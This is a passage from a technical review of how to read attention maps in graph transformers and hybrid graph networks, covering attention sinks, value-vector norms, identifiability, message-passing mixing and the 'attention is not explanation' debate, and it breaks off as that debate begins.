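Earlier work had tested attention against the relations a task needs. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, designed tasks for which they could specify the correct weights. Their models gave each node a single weight for the whole graph, rather than weighting each pair of nodes, and dropped nodes with low weights before making a prediction. El and colleagues later adapted this thresholding to pairs of nodes.

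In the first task, the model counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue nodes. The correct weights are equal for all green nodes and zero for the rest. In the second, it counts triangles, and each node's correct weight is proportional to the number of triangles that contain it. In the third, it recognises handwritten digits from graphs of small image patches, and the correct weights are equal for all patches that are not black and zero for the rest. The weights in the third task are a rule of thumb, since not every one of these patches is needed to recognise a digit.

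Knyazev and colleagues trained some models only to give the right answer and others to match the correct attention weights as well. They tested both kinds on graphs like those in training and on harder graphs, which were larger or noisier or had new colours. The table gives average results for their strongest type of network. The AUROC here measures how well the attention weights separate nodes that matter from nodes that do not.

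| Task | AUROC, trained on answers | AUROC, trained also on weights | Accuracy on hardest test, answers only | Accuracy on hardest test, also on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green nodes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11% | 75% |
| Triangles | 0.77 | 0.96 | 26% | 48% |
| Digits | 0.78 | 1.00 | 77% | 86% |

A model with inaccurate attention could still perform well on graphs like those in training. One model that kept a fixed share of nodes counted green nodes with 100 percent accuracy on such graphs, although its attention had an average AUROC of only 0.79. Its accuracy fell to 11 percent on larger graphs. Across all the counting tests, accuracy approached 100 percent only when attention was almost perfect, and it dropped noticeably even at an AUROC of 0.99.

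Knyazev and colleagues trained models on the green-node task from 100 random starting points. Whether a model learned the task depended largely on how close its starting weights were to the correct ones, and models that began far away never recovered. The researchers' explanation is that a node's weight also scales how much the rest of the network learns from it. If an important node starts with a low weight, the network learns little from it, so training does little to raise the weight. An attention map from one training run may therefore reflect the starting weights as much as the task.

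Knyazev and colleagues also looked for the important nodes in models without attention, by removing one node at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. On the green-node task, these changes identified the correct nodes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all three networks they tried. The models had learned which nodes mattered even though they had no attention weights. On triangles and digits, the AUROC was lower, at 0.71 to 0.79.

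They then used the changes as training targets for attention, which requires no knowledge of the correct weights. The AUROC for green nodes rose from 0.67 to 1.00, and accuracy on the hardest test rose from 11 to 73 percent. Here, intervening on one model gave better information about the task than the attention weights another model had learned on its own.

### When a match or a mismatch is informative

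An attention map that matches the input graph is evidence of learning only if the architecture did not already give the model the edges. Masks and distance biases supply them directly, and positional encodings can supply them indirectly.

In a hybrid, message passing can also make attention match the known graph. After one layer, linked nodes have received information from each other and often from the same neighbours, so their vectors become more alike. Global attention in the next layer may then favour linked pairs even in an untrained model.

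Hiding some edges makes the test stricter. A researcher could remove 500 of Cora's 5,278 linked pairs, train the hybrid on the rest, and check whether the hidden pairs receive more attention than other unlinked pairs. The comparison pairs should have the same hop distance in the remaining graph and equally similar words. If the hidden pairs still receive more attention, and the difference is larger than in an untrained copy, the model has probably learned something about which papers cite each other. Showing that its predictions depend on this would require an intervention.

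A mismatch between attention and the graph is informative if the task requires the graph's relation and the model can use that relation only through attention. Both conditions held in the green-node task, where the model discarded nodes with low attention weights, and wrong weights coincided with failure on larger graphs. In a hybrid, message passing already carries information along the input edges, so global attention may ignore those edges without hurting performance. A hybrid trained on Cora could rely heavily on citations even if its global attention map doesn't reflect them.

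## Nodes that receive attention from almost every other node

Maps of global attention often contain vertical lines, or column patterns, where most nodes place much of their weight on the same source node. Such a node can contribute almost nothing to the output, although researchers have interpreted these nodes as references, hubs or stores of information.

### Measuring a column

The brightness of a column is the average weight that its node receives:

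$$s_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_{ij}$$

*Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) calls this average the sink score. The scores of all $n$ nodes sum to 1, so the baseline, an equal share, is $1/n$. Bismuth counts a node as a sink in a head if its score exceeds 0.3, a threshold taken from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). For a molecule of 23 atoms, this threshold is about seven times the baseline. In Cora, a node with a score of 0.01 would be far below the threshold, but it would receive 27 times the baseline and could form a visible line. For large graphs, the multiple of the baseline is therefore more informative than the fixed threshold.

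Some columns come from the way the researcher made the map or encoded the graph. Biccari and colleagues showed that multiplying the maps of many layers produces columns, so a column should also be visible in a single layer's map. Positional encodings from the graph Laplacian can also create columns because the eigenvectors' signs are arbitrary. Bismuth ran trained models on rings of identical atoms, where no atom differs from any other. A transformer with Laplacian encodings put 0.999 of its attention on one atom, while models whose encodings respect the ring's symmetry spread their attention evenly. If a column moves when the researcher flips the signs, it does not reflect a property of the node.

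### Four explanations and their predictions

A node that receives attention from almost every other node may be a reference example that the model compares other nodes to when classifying them. This is how El and colleagues interpret their "reference nodes". Or it may be an influential hub whose own features affect predictions across the graph, as Wu and colleagues suggest for SGFormer.

A third possibility is that the node stores graph-wide information, which it collects in early layers and passes to the other nodes in later ones. Some models have an extra node that can do this. The model in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) has a readout token that acts as a virtual node connected to all the others, and the model predicts properties of the whole graph from that token's vector. GraphTrans also has a readout token.

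Finally, the node may be an attention sink. The weights in a softmax row must sum to 1, so a head has to assign all of its weight even when no node contains useful information. If it assigns that weight to a node with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero.

These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the node. Suppose that in one head, every node of the path graph 1–2–3–4–5 gives node 5 the same weight $w$. The head's output for node $i$ is then

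$$z_i=w\,v_5+(1-w)\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the weighted average of the other nodes' values, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The column adds the same vector to every node, and it also reduces the contribution of all the other sources. With $w=0.8$, it shrinks that contribution to a fifth.

Setting $v_5$ to zero removes the added vector but leaves the reduction in place. Masking node 5 before the softmax removes both, so the output becomes $r_i$. If node 5 is a sink whose value vector is already close to zero, setting it to zero changes almost nothing, but masking the node makes the head's output five times as large. A large change after masking is therefore not evidence that the node's content mattered.

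| Explanation | Mask the node | Swap its input features | Set its value vector to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference example | Predictions change for the nodes that rely on the comparison | Little change if the new features belong to the same class, more if they do not | Predictions change |
| Influential hub | Predictions change across the graph | Predictions change with the new features | Predictions change across the graph |
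| Store of graph-wide information | Predictions change, unless another node takes over | Little change, because the stored information comes from other nodes | Predictions change, mainly if done in the later layers |
| Attention sink | Other sources contribute more, so predictions may change | Little change, though the column may move to another node | Almost no change |

More than one explanation can be true of the same node, because different heads may use it differently. In a hybrid, deleting the node from the graph also removes its edges from message passing, so a researcher who wants to test its column of the attention map should change only the attention branch.

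### Sinks, massive activations and registers

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as a few uninformative tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention and make models harder to interpret. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. Gu and colleagues found that 99 percent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. The figure was still 91 percent when the input was random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on meaning. The figure fell to zero when the input was a single token repeated many times, which gives all positions the same internal vector.

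The first token received a large attention weight, but its value vector was much shorter than the other tokens' vectors, so it added little to the output. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that did not have to sum to 1, and the models developed no sinks. This supports the view that sinks arise at least partly because softmax forces the weights to sum to 1.

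A sink can still be useful. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest, so it changes the current token's vector very little. When the researchers removed the first token, Gemma's attention became more even, and the effect of changing one word spread further through the text. They conclude that sinks protect deep models from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks lowers the performance of language models, while moderately weakening them improves it.

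Sinks often coincide with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separated the two by training language models with different kinds of normalisation, the step that rescales vectors between operations. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also suppressed massive activations while keeping the sinks. Measuring a token's activations is therefore not a substitute for measuring the attention it receives.

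The best evidence for the storage explanation comes from image models, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2 percent of the patches in DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches appeared mostly in uniform background areas and caused bright spots in the attention maps.

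Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors. The classifiers identified a patch's position from 41.7 percent of ordinary vectors and 22.8 percent of long ones. On a set of aircraft pictures, they identified the type of aircraft from 17.1 percent of ordinary vectors and 79.1 percent of long ones. The long vectors had apparently lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole picture.

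The researchers then trained models with register tokens, extra inputs that do not correspond to any patch. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and performance stayed about the same or improved. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons and obtained similar results by adding registers to an already trained model. These experiments show that an unremarkable patch can hold information about the whole image, but not that every bright column marks such a patch.

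### Graph tokens in language models

In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much prominent tokens matter in two language models that receive a graph as a series of tokens alongside a written question. LLaGA starts the series with the node to be classified, followed by sampled neighbours arranged in a tree of fixed size. If a node has too few neighbours, padding tokens fill the gaps. LLaGA uses 111 graph tokens for node classification and 222 for link prediction. TEA-GLM summarises the neighbourhood with a graph neural network and converts the summary into only five tokens.

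Zhang and colleagues defined sinks by activation size. They normalised each token's vector and counted the token as a sink if any of the few dimensions that produced large spikes had an absolute value of at least 15. Most sinks were early in the sequence. In LLaGA, the two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, and the node to be classified was never a sink.

The sink tokens did not always receive the most attention. TEA-GLM's sinks were mostly its first two tokens, but the last three often received more attention. LLaGA's attention maps had narrow vertical bands, only some of which coincided with the sinks.

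The researchers then removed the two strongest sinks, removed two random non-sink tokens, or swapped the positions of two sinks and two other tokens. The table gives node classification accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 draws for random removals and five for swaps.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Two strongest sinks removed | Two random others removed | Positions exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
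| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.00 | 77.00 | 74.36 | 76.64 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.40 | 88.00 | 80.48 | 87.74 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.60 | 95.00 | 89.16 | 94.12 |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.67 | 56.67 | 44.40 | 56.40 |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.33 | 13.00 | 12.80 | 12.87 |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.67 | 83.67 | 83.40 | 83.27 |

In LLaGA, removing the strongest sinks lowered performance by at most 0.4 percentage points, whereas removing two other tokens lowered it by 2.6 to 7.9 points. In TEA-GLM, the two removals differed clearly only on Arxiv. The contrast was also weaker in link prediction, and for TEA-GLM on PubMed, removing the sinks lowered performance slightly more (from 62.33 to 60.67 percent) than removing other tokens did (to 61.42 percent).

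Moving LLaGA's sinks to the front of the sequence changed node classification accuracy by less than one point. In link prediction, moving all of them to the front lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sinks are not the main carriers of information about the graph. For LLaGA, the comparison confounds being a sink with being padding, because the two removed sinks were padding, which by design contains no information about the graph, while the random tokens could be real neighbours. Removing two padding tokens that were not sinks would have been a better control. TEA-GLM has no padding of this kind, so its result on Arxiv is stronger evidence that a token can have prominent activations without being important.

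The fewer real neighbours a LLaGA series contained, the more attention its two strongest padding sinks received, which also fits the idea that sinks absorb spare attention. After the researchers removed all the sinks they had detected, new ones appeared throughout LLaGA's series, but rarely in TEA-GLM. A model may therefore tolerate the loss of a sink because another token takes its place.

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to an internal vector to see which word the vector most resembles. From about layer 20 onward, the closest word for TEA-GLM's sink tokens was often "paper", though its probability was low. "Paper" is a general word in data about publications and indicates neither a paper's class nor its place in the graph. However, a vector may contain information the model uses even if it doesn't resemble a relevant word.

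The results do not transfer directly to hybrids. Both language models were trained on text, where the first token attracts attention, and they read the graph tokens in a fixed order. A hybrid has no first node, and programs that pad graphs to a common size normally mask the padding. A hybrid also has message passing, which can deliver a node's information without attention. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues removed the tokens with large activations, not those that received the most attention. Their study is a reason to test prominent nodes in a hybrid but does not predict the outcome.

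### Columns in graph transformers and hybrids

Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, argue that graphs lack natural sinks like the common function words that can absorb spare attention in a sentence, because all nodes begin as equally suitable targets. In their view, softmax then forces each head to spread weight over many irrelevant pairs. The gate they added to GraphGPS multiplies each number in a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. In such a model, a head with a very bright column in its attention map can have almost no influence if these factors are close to 0.

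Bismuth found that sinks form in GraphGPS. The experiments used ZINC, a set of molecules with about 23 atoms each, and ten-layer models that predict a property of the whole molecule. The sink rate is the largest share of a layer's heads that have the same node as their sink, averaged over molecules and taken from the layer where it is highest. For GraphGPS it was 0.415, or between one and two of the layer's four heads. Without message passing it was 0.507, and the margins of error overlapped, so message passing does not produce the sinks.

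The scoring rule made a much larger difference. GRIT, a graph transformer without message passing, has a scoring rule that limits the effect of long vectors, and its sink rate was 0.090. Replacing that rule with the usual dot product raised the rate to 0.680. Bismuth also doubled the length of one random atom's vector. That atom became a sink in up to 11.5 percent of heads in GraphGPS, but in at most 0.2 percent in GRIT. A column can therefore appear because a node's vector is long, regardless of what information the vector contains.

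The graph sets limits as well. Nodes that the model cannot tell apart must receive the same average weight, so if all features in the path graph are identical, nodes 1 and 5 can each receive at most half of the attention. Node 3 has no such counterpart and could receive all of it. For a node to reach a sink score of $\varepsilon$, the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in some row must also be at least

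$$\ln\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.3$, this is 2.2 in a molecule of 23 atoms and 7.1 in Cora. On the molecules, the limits set by symmetry and by the distance over which nodes attend ruled out a sink in at most 5.1 percent of heads.

To test whether the brightest column mattered, Bismuth set all attention to the most-attended atom to zero in every layer, without rescaling the other weights. This has the same effect as setting the atom's value vectors to zero. In GraphGPS, the resulting error was 1.01 times the error from doing the same to a random atom. In GRIT, it was 2.06 times. The GraphGPS result fits the sink explanation, because removing a reference, a hub or a store should increase the error more than removing a random atom. In GRIT, the most-attended atoms mattered more than random ones, so a bright column alone does not show whether an atom is a sink.

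The ratio does not show how much either change raised the error, so it would also be near 1 if both raised it by the same large amount. Bismuth tested one atom per molecule, chosen by its total attention over all layers, so the test could miss a node that matters in a single head.

In GraphGPS, the virtual node received the most attention in only 10 percent of molecules, even though it was an obvious place to put spare attention weight. In the rest, an atom received the most. Where the virtual node did receive the most attention, its value vector was about a tenth of the average length, as expected if it was acting as a sink.

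Massive activations also occur in graph transformers. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) found them in the vectors of edges. On ZINC, they occurred on single and double bonds but not on triple bonds, which make up 0.26 percent of the edges. When the researchers joined a dummy node to every atom and retrained the model, the massive activations moved to the dummy node's edges. They infer that the model places massive activations on edges with little chemical information. They did not measure how much attention the dummy node received, so their results do not directly explain column patterns.

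### Published columns that still need a test

El and colleagues' idea that some nodes serve as references is still a hypothesis. Their global models use softmax and dot-product scores, the combination in which Bismuth most often found sinks. El and colleagues also describe some nodes as "pivotal" for predictions across the graph, but base this on the attention maps. Replacing a reference node with another of the same class, and then with one of a different class, would test whether the model uses it for comparison.

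The hubs that Wu and colleagues see in SGFormer are also untested. The sink explanation is less likely there because SGFormer's formula already places most of each node's weight on the node itself. For the same reason, the attention shown by a visible line may have little effect on the output.

Carotti's dominant cell in Berlin could be a hub, a store or a sink. Zeroing only that cell's value vectors, and comparing the effect with that of zeroing random cells' value vectors, would show whether its content matters.

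## What the map of a hybrid leaves out

A node's next vector depends on the attention weights and on the hybrid's value vectors, residual connections, feed-forward layers and message passing. An attention map shows only the weights, and each of the other components can change what a bright cell means.

### Value vectors

A large attention weight can contribute little to the output if the value vector it multiplies is short. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.02 contributes 0.018, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2 contributes 0.2.

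Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone:

$$\|w_{ij}\,f(h_j)\|,\qquad f(h)=(hW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn a node's vector into its value vector, and $W^O$ is the output matrix, which the layer applies to each head's weighted sum of value vectors. The measure includes the output matrix because it can shrink a long value vector or stretch a short one.

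They applied the measure to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT places much of its attention on a separator token that marks the end of each paragraph. For this token, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(h)$ was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to multiply the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Replacing weights with norms therefore changes a map most in the columns with the largest weights.

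In a second test, on a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each word to the source word with the largest weight or norm, then compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with norms. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5 percent with weights and 60.4 percent with norms. Using norms lowered the error rate, but the choice of layer affected it far more.

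With several heads, we must add the vectors before measuring the length, which gives $\|\sum_h w_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(h_j)\|$. If one head adds the vector (1, 0) for node 5 and another adds (−1, 0), node 5 contributes nothing, although both heads' maps show a weight on it.

Vectors from different source nodes can cancel in the same way, and the norm-weighted map does not show this. The map also counts anything the value vectors have in common as a contribution from each node. For example, the weights in a row sum to 1, so the bias $b^V$ adds the same vector to the output whatever the weights are, yet the map divides that vector among the source nodes.

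### Different weights with the same output

The value vectors also determine whether a different row of weights would have changed the attention output. Suppose the value vectors of nodes 1 to 5 in the path graph are the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If node 3 gives every node a weight of 0.2, the weighted sum is 3. If it gives itself 0.8 and every other node 0.05, the sum is also 3. The first row looks diffuse and the second looks local, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

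Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many rows of positive attention weights produce the same output whenever the number of attended items exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. The two-head models of El and colleagues split 128-number vectors between the heads, so each value vector has 64 numbers. For global attention on Cora's 2,708 papers, a row can vary in at least 2,643 independent directions without changing the head's output. A GAT row with five permitted sources usually can't vary this way, because the mask fixes all the other weights at zero.

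Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output. The remainder, called effective attention, is the same for all rows with the same output. In the example, it is 0.05, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.27 for both rows. These numbers do not sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are not shares. After this correction, BERT's middle layers no longer showed a peak of attention on the separator token.

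The original map still records the weights the model computed. But if many other rows of weights would have given a global head the same output, the exact weights in its row are weak evidence of what the later layers used.

### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

The residual connection adds the collected vector $z_i$ to the node's old vector $h_i$, and the map does not show which of the two is larger. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $z_i$ has length 1, adding $z_i$ turns the node's vector by at most about six degrees.

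The residual connection also limits what we can infer from a dark diagonal. A node may give itself no attention and still depend mainly on its own features, because the residual connection passes them on separately.

The feed-forward layer that follows moves no information between nodes, but it can block or amplify what attention has collected. Many such layers set negative numbers to zero. If attention adds 0.3 to an entry of −1 in a node's vector, the result is −0.7, which becomes 0, and the contribution disappears. If the entry was −0.1, the result is 0.2, which passes through. The same information can therefore affect two nodes differently even when their rows in the map are identical.

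### The message-passing branch

In a parallel hybrid such as GraphGPS, each layer sums a message-passing update $m_i$ and an attention update $t_i$. If the local branch is a GCN, all the attention maps together describe only $t_i$, which may be the smaller of the two updates.

A researcher can compare the two updates by recording both for every node during a normal run. Each recorded update should include any factor that scales its branch, such as the $1-\alpha$ in SGFormer, but not the node's old vector. If the code adds that vector inside each branch, the researcher has to subtract it before comparing them, or both updates will look large and similar.

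The simplest comparison is the attention branch's share of the two lengths, $\|t_i\|/(\|m_i\|+\|t_i\|)$. This ignores direction, so it helps to calculate a signed share as well:

$$s_i=\frac{t_i\cdot(m_i+t_i)}{\|m_i+t_i\|^2}$$

The signed shares of the two branches sum to 1. A negative value means that a branch works against the combined update.

| Message-passing update | Attention update | Attention's share of length | Attention's signed share |
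|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 25% | 25% |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 25% | 10% |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 25% | −50% |

A large attention update may still do little to distinguish nodes. If the global attention weights are equal, every node receives the same average vector, even if that vector is large. For predictions about individual nodes, the comparison should therefore be repeated after subtracting each branch's average update over the graph. The shared vector may be the useful part when the model makes predictions about whole graphs.

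Carotti recorded the updates of a layer-wise hybrid in this way, separating the GAT, the Performer and the feed-forward layers. Adding the recorded updates reproduced the nodes' final vectors, which confirms that none were missing. Carotti then drew how the vectors of 500 cells in Paris moved from one update to the next in four-layer versions of the models. The drawings show only two dimensions of the vectors, and Carotti warns that this can distort them. The shares above use all the dimensions and could be printed beside the attention map.

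They measure only the size of an update. A small update can change a prediction if two classes have almost equal scores, and later layers can discard a large update.

### Mixing before attention

Message passing also changes the node vectors before attention begins. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on every node within $k$ hops, so an attention weight on node $j$ applies to a summary of $j$'s surroundings.

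For example, suppose the path graph goes through two rounds of message passing with equal weights on each node and its neighbours. Node 5's vector then consists of 5/12 of its own features, 5/12 of node 4's and 1/6 of node 3's. If an attention head then gives node 1 the weights in the first row below, the second row shows how much of each node's original features it collects:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
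|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the map | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Share of original features | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The map gives node 4 a weight of only 0.05, but node 1 receives more from node 4's features than from any other node's. A real graph network also transforms the features between rounds, so the second row is only an approximate baseline.

Whether an attention map describes single nodes or mixtures of nodes depends on the model's layout. In GraphGPS, only the first layer's attention weights apply to unmixed nodes, because later layers receive mixtures. In a model that puts the graph network first, even the first attention map describes mixtures.

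#### Whether tokens keep their identity

Transformers mix their inputs even without message passing. Brunner and colleagues tested whether a token's vector in BERT still indicates which word it came from. They trained a linear map to turn each vector back into the original word's vector, then picked the word in the same passage whose vector was closest to the result. In the last layer, this method identified 93 percent of the tokens correctly.

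They also used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each vector. The median contribution of a token's own word was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different word contributed the most for 30 percent of the tokens.

The two results are compatible because identifying a word among the roughly 58 tokens of a passage takes little information. A contribution of 10.7 percent is still about six times an equal share. Labeling a column with a token's name is therefore reasonable, but it is wrong to assume that the column contains only that token's content.

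Nodes in a hybrid can lose their identity more completely. Suppose two linked nodes share all their other neighbours, and a graph network averages each node with its neighbours without a residual connection. After one round, the two nodes have identical vectors, so every attention head gives them the same weight. A researcher could repeat Brunner and colleagues' test on a hybrid by trying to recover each node's original features from its vector just before the attention step.

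### GraphTrans and the five-hop link

The effect of mixing is directly relevant to a published map from GraphTrans, a model designed by Wu and colleagues (a different group from the designers of SGFormer). They trained GraphTrans on Code2, where each graph is the syntax tree of a Python function and the model predicts the words in the function's name. The map comes from the first transformer layer and shows a randomly chosen tree with 18 nodes, plus a nineteenth row and column for the readout token.

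In this map, node 17 gives a large weight to node 8, five hops away. Wu and colleagues take this weight as evidence that "long-range relationships are indeed important".

#### What the two nodes already share

For Code2, Wu and colleagues put a four-layer graph network in front of the transformer. The path from node 17 to node 8 passes through four nodes, a, b, c and d in that order. When attention begins, the vectors for nodes 17 and 8 both already depend on all four. Because the graph is a tree, both vectors also depend on any other neighbours of b and c. Neither vector yet contains the other node's features.

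The size of the overlap depends on the tree, but a long path without branches gives a baseline. After four rounds with equal weights, nodes 8 and 17 each get 23 percent of their vector from their own features and 38 percent from the four shared nodes. The large weight between them therefore connects two overlapping regions, and the information that node 17 collects through it comes from one to nine hops away. The link is less precise than the distance of five hops suggests, but it is still not local.

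Several details of the model could change this calculation:

- *Depth.* *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which supplies Code2, describes its own baselines for whole graphs as having five layers, whereas Wu and colleagues give four as the benchmark's default. With five, each node's vector would already contain the other's features.
- *Extra edges.* According to the documentation of OpenGT, a software library for graph transformers, the benchmark's example code for Code2 adds edges between successive tokens of the program. If GraphTrans used them, messages may have needed fewer than five steps.
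- *A virtual node.* The most accurate version of GraphTrans adds a node connected to all the others during message passing. Information can then travel between any two nodes in two rounds, so every vector depends on the whole tree before attention begins.
- *Original features.* One version also passes each node's unmixed features to the transformer. In that version, the weight on node 8 could reflect node 8's own content.

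Wu and colleagues do not state which version or which head produced the map.

#### What the bright cells can support

In such a small tree, some attention is certain to go to distant nodes. If the weights were equal, each of the 19 source nodes would receive about 0.05, and nodes at least two hops away would together receive about 80 percent of the weight in an average row. One bright cell among 361, from one tree, does not show that the model generally relies on distant relations.

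The cell may not matter for the prediction either. Node 17's weight on node 8 can affect the output only if the readout token later collects information from node 17, directly or through other nodes. The token can also attend to node 8 itself, which makes the link to node 17 unnecessary.

Many nodes in the map also attend to the readout token, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they may be getting "graph-general memory" from it. In the first transformer layer, the token has the same learned vector for every program, so attending to it cannot give a node any information about the particular program. The nodes could be using the vector as a useful constant, or the token could be an attention sink.

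### Accuracy as separate evidence

Accuracy is the better argument for GraphTrans. The table gives test scores with and without the transformer, measured by F1 on Code2 and by average precision on Molpcba, a dataset of molecules. GIN is another message-passing network.

| Dataset and graph network | Without transformer | With transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Code2, GCN | 0.151 | 0.175 |
| Code2, GCN with virtual node | 0.160 | 0.183 |
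| Molpcba, GIN | 0.227 | 0.276 |
| Molpcba, GIN with virtual node | 0.270 | 0.276 |

On the molecular data, a virtual node provides most of the gain without any attention map. All nodes can exchange information through it, so the model may have needed information from the whole molecule but few specific links between distant atoms. On Code2, the transformer adds about as much with the virtual node as without it.

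A transformer that received no edges scored 0.167 on Code2, higher than either graph network alone. The node features in the benchmark's example include each node's depth in the tree, so the model may still have had some information about the structure. But its score suggests that access to the contents of all the nodes is useful in itself, however far apart they are.

Wu and colleagues also trained a GCN with a virtual node, froze it, and trained a transformer on its output. The score rose from 0.1574 to 0.1616. When they let the graph network keep learning alongside the transformer, the score reached 0.1733. They conclude that the transformer learns information the graph network misses. But about three quarters of the total gain appeared only when both parts could change, so the attention maps alone cannot account for it.

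The comparison of readout methods raises a further doubt about the long-range reading. The model scored 0.151 on Code2, the same as a plain GCN, when it averaged the transformer's node vectors to make its prediction, and 0.178 when it used the readout token. Nodes could attend to distant nodes in both cases, so the improvement may come more from the token's ability to weight some nodes above others than from links such as the one between nodes 17 and 8. Retraining the model so that only the readout token can attend to other nodes would separate the two effects.

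### Maps rebuilt after the run

Hybrids with linear attention, such as Carotti's with Performer, produce no global attention map. Performer transforms the queries and keys with a function $\phi$ that makes their entries non-negative, then calculates $\phi(Q)\,(\phi(K)^{T}V)$. The product in brackets is a small matrix whose size does not depend on the number of nodes. Performer then divides each row of the result by a normalising factor.

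To rebuild the missing weights, Carotti ran the trained model up to the chosen layer, extracted the queries and keys of each head, applied the layer's own $\phi$, and calculated

$$\hat M_{ij}=\frac{\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)}{\sum_m \phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_m)}$$

The layer applied this table implicitly, so multiplying it by the value vectors should reproduce the layer's output, apart from rounding. This is a better check than the row sums, which equal 1 by construction.

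Softmax attention could give quite different weights with the same queries and keys. In a simplified case, $\phi$ only sets negative numbers to zero. The query is (1, 1) and the keys are (6, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), so the dot products are 6, 3 and 0. The rebuilt weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while scaled softmax attention would give 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. A researcher who applied a softmax to the extracted queries and keys would get a sharper map that the model never used.

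The same difference matters when comparing models. A Performer map may look more diffuse than a softmax map because of its formula, even if both models learned similar queries and keys. The rank of a Performer map also cannot exceed the number of entries in $\phi(q)$. On a graph with more nodes than that, the layer cannot make every node attend only to itself, so the lack of a clean diagonal may be due to the architecture.

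Performer can also use random numbers in $\phi$ to approximate softmax attention. The rebuilt map must then use the same random numbers as the original run, because new ones give somewhat different weights. More random features reduce the approximation error.

Rebuilding the full map uses the memory that the model was designed to save. For Arxiv's 169,343 papers, the map would take about 115 gigabytes per head and layer at four bytes per cell. To study one prediction, a researcher can rebuild only the relevant rows, each of which has one weight per node.

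## The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

Since 2019, language researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Graph researchers often cite this dispute, but the original experiments used text models with far simpler attention than a hybrid's. Some of the arguments carry over to graphs, and whether others do depends on how similar a node's neighbours are.

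### Two requirements for an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned the common practice of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. They argued that if this practice were sound, attention weights should have two properties:

- *Consistency.* The weights should correlate with other measures of how important each input is.
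- *Exclusivity.* Different weights should lead to different predictions. If they do not, the alternative weights are an equally plausible explanation.

The names of these properties follow the main reply, by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the model gave the word "waste" a large weight in a negative film review. They found different weights, concentrated on the word "was", that led to the same prediction. In their view, the two words cannot both be responsible for it, so highlighting "waste" is misleading.

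In their models, an encoder first turns each word into a vector. The encoder is usually a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each vector also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention step then gives each word a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average of the vectors. These weights correspond to one row of one attention map, and no residual connection or message-passing branch carries information around the attention step.

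Jain and Wallace tested models on seven two-class tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital records. They also tested them on question answering and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

#### Correlation with other measures

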